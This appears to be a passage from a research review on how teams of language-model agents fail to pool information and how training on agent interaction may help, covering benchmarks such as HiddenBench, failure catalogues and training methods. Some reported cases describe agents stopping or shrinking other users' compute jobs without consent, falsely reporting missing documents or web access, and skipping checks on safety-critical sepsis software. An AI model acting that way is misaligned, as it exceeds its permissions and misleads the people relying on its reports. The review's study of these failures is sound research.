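In these tasks, each partner knows that the other has something they need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies groups whose members do not know that the others have information they need. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, adapts an old social psychology design in which the facts that every member has point to the wrong answer.

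In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-stocked hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the fact that a supply truck has met a massive fire on the way to the tunnel. The agents must pool these facts to see that North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice.

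Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents reached the right answer after discussion 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, while several versions of GPT-5 did no better than much smaller models. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues gave three of them to human groups and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

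| Correct choices (%) | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the humans' starting score and their score with all the facts, and about 31% of the corresponding gap for GPT-4.1. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), human groups also spend much more time on facts that everyone knows than on facts that only one member knows. A model that learned to hold discussions from human text might therefore have learned this fault, in which case more of the same text would not help.

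Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 tasks to find the point of failure. In one version, every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. In a third, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, before anyone voted.

| Correct choices (%) | Free discussion | Summaries | Share and challenge | Full disclosure |
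|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 98.2 |

The agents scored nearly perfectly after full disclosure, which leaves little doubt that they could use the facts but had failed to bring them up. The exact size of the gains is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% in free discussion on the full benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with 17% on these 18 tasks.

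Ordinary prompting helped less. On the first three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Larger groups also tended to gain less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 points with three agents but made almost no difference with seven. However, Li and colleagues tested the larger groups on only five tasks each.

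### Two catalogues of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 trajectories from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. The types fall into three groups: faults in system design, such as badly specified roles; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information another agent needs; and poor checking of the result.

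Only the middle group of failures is clearly about collaboration, since design faults are the developer's responsibility and a single agent can also fail to check its work. Cemri and colleagues improved some systems by changing the roles or structure while keeping the same model, and a shortage of training data would not have prevented those improvements. They also remark that base models are generally not pretrained on such exchanges between agents. This is close to the coverage hypothesis, but a catalogue of failures cannot test that hypothesis, and the models in the catalogue are now old.

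*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar catalogue for agents with different owners. The 2,500 runs used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and a directory of the other agents it could contact.

Whether an agent contacted anyone depended mainly on how its task was worded. If the task said that a particular colleague had a missing document, the agent asked for it. Agents often contacted no one when the task didn't mention that anything was missing, and some reported that the document was "not provided" even though a colleague in the directory had it. HiddenBench found much the same failure in models a year older.

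No agent in any of the runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the others accepted this and stopped trying to use the web. A team like this is no more reliable than its least reliable agent, unless the surrounding software checks the agents' claims.

### Teams that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured how checking changes when one model's work is split among a team. They asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if missed. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

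In the basic team, a project manager split the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's software, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not always grow with capability. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

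Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing cases, or to fix it when they did. The researchers calculated how many more cases each set-up caught than the basic team, averaged over the models, then repeated the calculation while holding constant whether any agent had tested the software, discovered the problem and fixed it. A single agent's advantage over the basic team fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it.

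| Compared with the basic team | More sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Naming a safety lead recovered the entire average loss, although it worked unevenly with two of the models. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them check more. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

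The 84% may be too high. The model that recorded the three behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The safety lead's success is firmer evidence because it comes from changing the team and measuring the software. The same model, with no change in training, checked the whole system once it was given that job.

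### One agent for each user

Those teams had a common goal. When several people each send their own agent to a shared calendar or budget, the agents have different goals and nobody is in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares such teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, in 77 scenarios. It covers Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every environment. The table gives the Claude results for teams whose agents could message each other.

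| Outcome (%) | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared queue for code changes: value merged, relative to the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Full clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked, facts given in one call | 83.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
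| The same, facts spread over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

The causes differed by environment. With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, missing information explains little of Opus 5's shortfall. For 57% of the patients it failed in the scattered condition, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action but still did not make the booking. Opus 5 also did better when its agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

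A fourth environment had agents arrange group meals and trips. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, some agent sent this request to the agent placing the order, but the request was in the ordering agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The harness delivered messages between an agent's turns, so an agent could order before it received the request. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

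### When a team does better

Teams of agents are clearly useful when a job is too large for one context or divides into parts that can proceed at the same time. Paliskara and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. Many agents worked together to produce it. They also cite earlier work in which adding coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to follow in order. The benefit of dividing the work therefore has to outweigh the difficulty of keeping the agents in agreement.

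Working in a team often doesn't help models answer short questions. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using five open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on six tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The single agent was the most accurate in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and test, mostly in mathematics and with the smaller models. A team came first in the other 17, but with four kinds of team against one single agent, a team would often come first by chance. A developer also has to choose the kind of team in advance, so the practical case for teams is weaker than 17 out of 30 suggests.

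Teams do better when something resolves the conflicts between their members. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), several agents each planned routes for some of the robots on a shared map. With a correction step, the team avoided collisions in all 20 runs on one map, and its routes were typically slightly better than a single agent's, with a median score of 151 compared with 155 (lower is better, and the best possible was 147). Without correction, eight of ten runs ended in collisions. In seven of those, the agents had stopped revising their routes even though collisions remained.

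Shared priorities can also help a team outperform a coordinator. With the shared budget, a team of Claude agents beat the coordinator for groups of four and eight users, though not for the largest groups, once it had a lead told to rank jobs by value. In the queue for code changes, telling the agents the release manager's order of priorities and having a lead drop the last item raised the value merged to 97%, above the coordinator's 92% and 93%. Clinic teams did best when given explicit rules to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. However, the coordinator did not receive these rules, which might have helped it just as much.

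### Is missing training data the cause?

Premise 3 of the coverage hypothesis is that failures like these come from too little relevant training data. None of these studies varied the training data, so they can support the premise only indirectly, by ruling out other explanations. Three other explanations are hard to rule out.

*Instructions and organisation.* Naming a safety lead, requiring agents to challenge the favourite option and telling clinic agents to book the same day all produced large gains without any training. The models therefore had much of the ability they needed but did not use it by default. This refutes the claim that models cannot collaborate because they never learned how. It is weaker evidence against the claim that sparse training data make them unreliable, because a few worked examples in the prompt also improved GPT-4's arithmetic in base 9, where the errors were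 probably due to rarity in the training data. A model with more practice in teams might check the whole system without being told.

Developers train chat models to be agreeable assistants that answer promptly and keep to what the user asked for. An agent with those habits might accept a partner's first suggestion or leave a fault in someone else's module alone. Results from HiddenBench partly support this. Weaker groups converged early with messages like "I agree", and instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

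Other results fit less well. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models a fixed number of words to exchange and varied the number of turns allowed. More turns rarely helped, partly because the models stopped early. In one picture-matching game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, despite instructions to continue until it was sure. Eisenstein and colleagues examined features of the dialogues, including sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), and found no single linguistic explanation. Deference also can't explain why GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents with a shared computing budget stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run.

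Even where the assistant role makes a model work poorly with other agents, training-data coverage is part of the cause, since post-training data seem to contain hardly any partners of equal standing. To find out which change matters, an experiment would have to add such partners in one run and reward well-founded disagreement in another.

*The task itself.* Some collaboration is difficult for any reasoner, however well trained. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple game. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ each be +1 or −1 at random. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They have to choose between two actions, and the probability that the first is correct is

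$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns and may say only which action they currently favour. If b₁ is +1, Alice favours the first action. Bob now knows b₁, and his estimate is 0.85 or 0.55 depending on b₂, so he favours the first action either way and Alice learns nothing from his reply. When b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, the true probability is 0.45, and they agree on the wrong action. The same happens in reverse when b₁ is −1, so two perfect reasoners choose wrongly a quarter of the time. If Bob could share his estimate of 0.55, Alice would work out b₂ and choose correctly.

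Another difficulty is that identical agents tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread themselves over shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups of a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average, and groups of Gemini completed 5.04. When each agent in a group also received a different number, both averages rose to 7.25. Giving everyone in a group the same number did not help Sol at all, even though the full set of prompts across all groups was the same as when the numbers differed within each group. The improvement came from differences between group members, which no individual agent could have created by knowing more.

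The maze study's split-map condition and HiddenBench's full-disclosure condition show that the underlying problems are not too hard for the models, but not how well a good communicator would do under the same rules. The only comparison of that kind here is with human groups. In HiddenBench, the humans gained more from discussion than GPT-4.1 but still fell well short. Eisenstein and colleagues found that people matched the models' success with fewer words because their conversations were more coherent. People therefore do somewhat better at the same tasks, so models have room to improve, though less than a comparison with a single agent that has all the information suggests.

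Missing training data is a plausible cause of the most specific failures, such as never agreeing on a coordinate system or never asking what a partner knows. A model could learn to do both from examples, and the trouble that distilled models have with partners hints that training affects these skills. Missing data doesn't explain well why a model places an order before a message arrives, and it isn't needed to explain faults that disappear when someone is put in charge. To test whether it causes the other failures, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, only one of them with practice working with partners, and then test both with partners neither had met.

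## Training models on interaction between agents

Several groups have trained small open models on interaction with other agents to find out whether it makes them better at teamwork. The training usually helped, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks unlike those in training. But most of the trained models worked with copies of themselves or with partners from the same training run, so the results are weak evidence of how they would work with unfamiliar agents.

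### Why a team is hard to train

When RL gives every agent the same reward for the team's result, it can discourage useful messages and reward agents that contributed nothing. Suppose four agents discuss where to store relief supplies and choose the wrong warehouse because three of them ignored the decisive fact, which the fourth had mentioned in the first round. Penalising all four discourages that useful message along with the rest.

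GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt, has a further problem when agents work in teams. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that attempts diverge once agents start replying to each other, so an agent may face a different prompt in each attempt. GRPO still compares the attempts as if the prompts were the same. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes work in which unmodified GRPO was unstable with several agents, and normalising each agent's advantages separately restored convergence.

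Partners also change as they learn, so a habit that works early in training may fail later. Keeping the partner fixed avoids this but can teach the wrong lesson, as Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, show with a small game. An agent can contribute a half-formed idea, which earns R_col, or work alone, which earns the larger R_ind. If both agents contribute, they solve the problem together on the next turn, and each earns R_syn. When the partner contributes with probability π, contributing pays only if

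$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

If the rewards are 1 for joint success, 0.6 for working alone and 0.3 for contributing, an agent's partner must contribute at least 75% of the time for contributing to be worthwhile. An agent trained with a partner fixed at 70% therefore learns to work alone, although both would earn more if both contributed. In simulations of 10 and 20 turns, Park and colleagues found that agents trained against fixed partners tended to avoid collaborating, while two agents that learned together collaborated much more.

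### Putting a value on each message

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSIR, a method that addresses the problem of credit with a task simple enough for software to calculate the value of each message. Two to four agents must pick the option with the highest total rating from a set of four, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents need to report those and ask for the ones they lack. In some versions, as in HiddenBench, the ratings that all the agents can see favour the wrong option.

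The agents write in ordinary language. A language model that is not being trained, helped by a set of rules, extracts the ratings that each message reports and any rating it requests. A Bayesian evaluator then calculates what each agent could infer. Let K_i be the ratings that agent i has seen or heard. The evaluator treats every complete table with a single best option as equally likely at the start, so the probability that option y is best is a simple proportion:

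$$P(y \mid K_i) = \frac{\text{number of tables matching } K_i \text{ in which } y \text{ is best}}{\text{number of tables matching } K_i}$$

Twenty ratings with three possible values each allow about 3.5 billion tables, before removing ties. The evaluator calculates the probability of each possible total for each option, so it doesn't have to list every table.

*Team surprisal* measures how far the n agents' information is from identifying the correct option, y*:

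$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

An agent adds 2 bits to team surprisal if its information gives the correct option a probability of 1/4, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and nothing if it is 1. The evaluator raises any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 so that the total stays finite. The value of a message is the amount by which it lowers team surprisal.

In an example from Chen, Lin and colleagues, only Agent 1 knows that Option A has a safety rating of +1. Hearing this lets Agents 2 and 3 each raise the probability they give the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. This lowers each listener's surprisal by 1 bit, so the message is worth 2 bits. In training, a listener normally has a 30% chance of missing a message, so the software multiplies the value by 0.7 and credits Agent 1 with 1.4. It also deducts 0.01 for each rating reported. If both listeners already knew the rating,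 Agent 1 would get no credit, but the deduction would still apply.

An agent earns a positive reward for reporting a rating only if the rating is true and the agent has seen or heard it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. Inventing a rating brings an extra penalty. A true rating can temporarily raise team surprisal, for example by revealing the best option's one weakness. In that case the software applies only the usual deduction, because a further penalty would teach agents to hide inconvenient facts.

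A question conveys no rating, so the software scores it as if the agent who knows the answer had replied truthfully. If Agent 2 had asked for Option A's safety rating before Agent 1 mentioned it, the question would have had a potential value of 2 bits. The software reduces this value if Agent 1 may not get another turn, and gives no credit for repeating an unanswered question.

Agents also answer privately during and after the discussion, which shows whether they use what they hear. The score for a private answer has two parts: the evaluator's probability for the option the agent chose, and the share of the four totals the agent added up correctly from the ratings it had. So an agent that reasons well from misleading information can still score highly.

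One model plays every member of the team. At each turn it writes 16 possible messages, the software scores them all, and one chosen at random continues the discussion. All 16 are written from the same position, which avoids comparing messages from different conversations. Early in training the model rarely asked useful questions, so Chen, Lin and colleagues added a few demonstrations. They trained each model on three rounds of 60 games, which took about 15 hours.

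### Seven unseen tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the models on seven tasks outside the training environment. They compared CoSIR with RL in the same games that rewarded only the team's final result. Each score is the average of four runs.

| Task (%) | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Outcome-only RL | CoSIR | Gemma-3-4B, untrained | Outcome-only RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (private facts) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 33.9 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
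| SILO-BENCH (calculation with split data) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 33.3 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| SplitQA (facts from two documents) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 17.9 | 28.2 |
| MathChat (mathematics with feedback from tools) | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| BenchForm (answers under peer influence) | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
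| Collaboration Tax | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Average | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The third model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 47.6% before training, 47.8% after outcome-only RL and 51.1% after CoSIR. Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between runs. But CoSIR raised all seven scores for all three models, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

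CoSIR's gains average about 4 points. The largest gain for Qwen3-8B was on HiddenBench, the task most like the training games. Changing the rules of discussion had a much bigger effect in Li and colleagues' HiddenBench experiments with GPT-4.1, but CoSIR needs no special rules after training. Two of the seven tasks involve no live discussion among several agents. In BenchForm, the model sees what others think and then gives a single answer, and in MathChat, it works with software that runs its calculations.

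Outcome-only RL may have done worse partly because it received less feedback. It got one result per discussion, while CoSIR scored 16 candidate messages at every turn. The comparison is therefore better evidence for detailed feedback than for using team surprisal to calculate it.

The transcripts suggest how the training helped. In one SILO-BENCH problem, four agents had to count how many times "delta" appeared in a list of 16 words split among them. The untrained team shared only counts and agreed on 18, more than the number of words. In the trained team, one agent also miscounted, but it listed its words, and a teammate noticed the error and corrected the total to five.

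Such changes were modest overall. After training, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts on HiddenBench, up from 68.5%, and Gemma agents disclosed only 15.3%, up from 9.9%. When a language model classified failures in conversations from three of the tasks, the share in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which agents withheld information stayed at about 18.5%.

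Chen, Lin and colleagues tried to preserve the model's general ability by mixing ordinary prompts, paired with the original model's answers, into the training data. General ability hardly changed, with scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions moving by between −0.6 and +0.8 points.

### Training the team together

Park and colleagues' method, MAPoRL, trains agents jointly to debate. Each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own. A separate model estimates whether each answer is correct. An agent's reward depends on its own answer and on the later answers of all the agents, so helping the others can increase its reward.

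Researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on either school mathematics (GSM8K) or questions about whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI). They then tested each version in teams of three on the other subject.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
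| ANLI, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The trained teams finished 8 points ahead of the untrained teams on GSM8K and 4 points ahead on ANLI. Almost half of the lead on GSM8K and over a third of the lead on ANLI came from the untrained teams getting worse as they talked. In a separate check, training made almost no difference to how well the models answered alone, so the improvement came from the discussion. But all three agents saw the same question and all the answers. They learned to judge and revise answers, which is easier than finding out what a partner knows.

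In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to write code for a shared reward. One agent writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function that should use it, without seeing the helper's code. Their method, MAGRPO, subtracts the average reward of a group of joint attempts from each attempt's reward and uses the result to train both agents. The test problems come from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from exercises that divide naturally into parts.

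| Tests passed (%) | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, after one round of discussion | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, with error reports and a second attempt | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Joint training raised the pair's score by 19 points on the standard exercises and 31 on the divisible ones. On the standard exercises, a single 7-billion-parameter model still did better unless the pair received error reports, which the single model did not get. On the divisible exercises, the trained pair did better than the single model even without error reports.

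The reward included a bonus when the main function used the helper, and the agents found several ways to earn it. Often the helper did the core work and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. This is sensible if the helper is unreliable, but otherwise it duplicates work. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports that joint training produced even larger gains on planning puzzles, raising scores from a baseline of 14–47% to 96–99.5%. The gains were much smaller in coding (about 4 to 8 points) and mathematics (9 to 18 points).

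### Learning from games

Games provide unlimited practice with another player, and the rules determine who wins. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game against themselves. They tracked the average result separately for each role to correct for the advantage that the first player often has. Without this correction, the models almost entirely stopped writing out their reasoning.

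After training on all three games, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. So practice against another player can improve reasoning, but none of the eight tests involves a partner.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested the model in three new games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from another family. Its win rate rose from 7.8% to 31.6% at Snake, from 0.2% to 99.8% at a dice game and from 49.6% to 84.0% at a game of deception. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to follow the rules, since the ordinary chat version of the model, which had not practised the games, won 25.2%, 97.6% and 75.5%. Playing against an opponent is also poor practice for working with a teammate, because in these games one player's gain is the other's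 loss.

*MARSHAL* (2025), first released as *MARS*, adds cooperative games and reports that the skills carried over to general multi-agent systems. Its training games have only two players, and it proposes larger groups and simulated collaboration, such as software engineering, for future research.

### Imitating simulated conversations

SFT on conversations between agents is simpler than joint RL, but its results are inconsistent. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with untrained models and kept the best 1,280, all of which had reached the right answer. Fine-tuning on these lowered accuracy by about 11 points after each revision. Park and colleagues suggest that SFT may need far more examples or may be unsuited to the task. Another possible explanation is that the debates contained little good collaboration to imitate, since the untrained models gained little from talking to each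 other in these experiments.

A stronger teacher model may help. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on data that included debates simulated with GPT-5. The debating agents' average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 69.1% on the five question sets used in training, and from 36.6% to 40.6% on three sets not used in training. Even the smaller gain may not come from better teamwork, because the training data also included worked answers for a single agent.

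Simulated conversations can also teach an agent to ignore how others interpret its messages. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained agents to interrupt a group at useful moments and prompt it to reconsider, using dialogues in which GPT-4o played all the parts. In one task, the group chose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number. An agent might correctly suggest turning over the odd number without saying to leave the even number alone, and the group might then turn over all three cards.

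Nath and colleagues prove that common methods of training on preferred responses are optimal only if the partner acts on a message exactly as intended. In their simulations, an agent trained to account for partners reinterpreting its messages was significantly better at helping groups reach the right answer. Collecting more conversations would therefore not be enough if the training method ignored how partners acted on each message.

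### Lead agents and their subagents

Developers can also train a model to lead other agents, as Moonshot did with reinforcement learning for Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm. Other leading developers may do the same, but outsiders cannot tell how much of their models' skill at delegation comes from such training.

*SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as lead agents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents can wait for each other or repeat work, so developers who reward parallel work in training must also check that it helps. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how Moonshot's training affected Kimi.

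In a more controlled comparison, *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) found that a trained lead agent with fixed subagents did better than a trained single agent on research questions that needed tools. Training the lead and subagents together did better still, but this may be impractical for a company whose lead agent has to direct models the company does not control.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a lead agent built from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained on 4,470 SFT examples and 3,742 RL problems. Its subagents come from two model families and include larger Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When choosing SFT examples, the developers favoured attempts that had recovered from a tool failure, which many datasets filter out.

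### Partners the model has never met

Davidson and colleagues trace research on *ad hoc teamwork*, or working with strangers, to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. The goal is an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on a task they can all contribute to. A test must therefore vary the partner as well as the task. The maze study varied the partner by pairing o3 with GPT-4.1-mini, but it used existing models, so it could not measure the effect of training with partners.

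Self-play gives an agent no practice with partners trained separately. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, a model playing with its own copy can succeed whether the light means cat or dog, so nothing in training shows that the choice is arbitrary. A partner from another training run may use the opposite meaning.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this directly, though with small specialised agents that are not language models. Four agents hunt prey on a grid, in teams ranging from four agents that trained together to four taken from separate runs of the same method. Mixed teams did worse, because their agents had learned either different signals or different ways of dividing the hunt. One method that tied the agents' signals to human language lost about as much performance in mixed teams as one that let them invent their own, so agents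 that share a language may still have learned different habits.

The transfer results for language models mostly concern new tasks rather than new partners. CoSIR's scores come from teams of identical models. Park and colleagues trained Phi-3 together with Qwen2.5 and, in a separate pair, with Llama-3, and found that models with different strengths could do better together. Yuan, Fang and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) that cooperation with partners an agent never trained with remains the more pressing opportunity, because agents on real networks differ and often have different owners.

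The way CoSIR gives credit for messages should help agents work with unfamiliar partners. An agent earns credit for a message only if a fixed outside model and a set of rules can extract the ratings from it, so a private code that only the agent's copies understood would earn no credit for sharing or requesting information.

The evaluator takes reported ratings at face value, and an agent scores well on its private answers by doing the same, even when a report is false. Trusting reports is reasonable among teammates that lose points for inventing facts, but risky with another company's purchasing agent. CoSIR slightly raised scores on BenchForm, which tests answers under peer influence, so the training had not made the models more easily swayed on that test. However, BenchForm does not test bargaining with an agent that gains from lying.

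An agent could also work out during the task what kind of partner it has. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) had a language model classify teammates in the cooking game Overcooked from short records of their behaviour. Looking up similar examples made the classification more stable and helped the agent adapt across kitchen layouts. The method still needs examples of the relevant types of teammate, so it moves part of the coverage problem from the training data to the library of examples.

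Researchers could test whether CoSIR training transfers to unfamiliar partners by putting one trained Qwen3 agent in a HiddenBench team with three untrained Gemma agents, and comparing it with an untrained Qwen3 agent in the same position. The trained agent might share its own facts more readily, but the team would also need the other three agents' facts. The trained agent would have to ask for these, because its partners would not have been trained to volunteer them.

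## Failures that missing training data do not explain

Thin training data does not explain all the failures in tool use and collaboration that premise 3 of the coverage hypothesis attributes to it. Models often fail with spreadsheets, databases and text files, which are everywhere in training data. Teams of agents also miss faults when no member takes responsibility for the work as a whole. Other failures come from the length of a task, or from training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

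### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing a 50-step task, if its errors are independent and it cannot repair any of them:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$$

An agent can fail at a long task even when every step is familiar. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time, with a constant risk of failure for each minute the work would take a human. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long.

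Recovery changes the sum. Let q be the chance of an error at each step, and ρ the share of errors that the agent repairs in time. Over N steps, the chance of success is roughly

$$\left(1 - q(1-\rho)\right)^N$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step (q = 0.02) and a task takes 50 steps (N = 50), repairing half the errors raises the success rate from 36% to 61%, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to 90%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models recovery by giving the agent, at each step after an error, a chance r of repairing it and a chance b of failing for good. The share of errors repaired, ρ, is then r/(r + b). If b is 5%, the agent needs an r of 45% to repair nine-tenths of its errors.

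Errors in real agents are not independent. In an early coding agent built on GPT-4, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard edits fail more often, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is a poor way to predict success on a long task. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks attempted separately, which predicts 35% success on a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. Lenient grading explains part of the gap, because the chain test checks only the final result and the earlier results that matter to it. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), success across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the same calculation from the average predicts about 34%. One of the ten, Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted, solving 22.2% of long tasks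 when its score on short ones predicted 33.0%.

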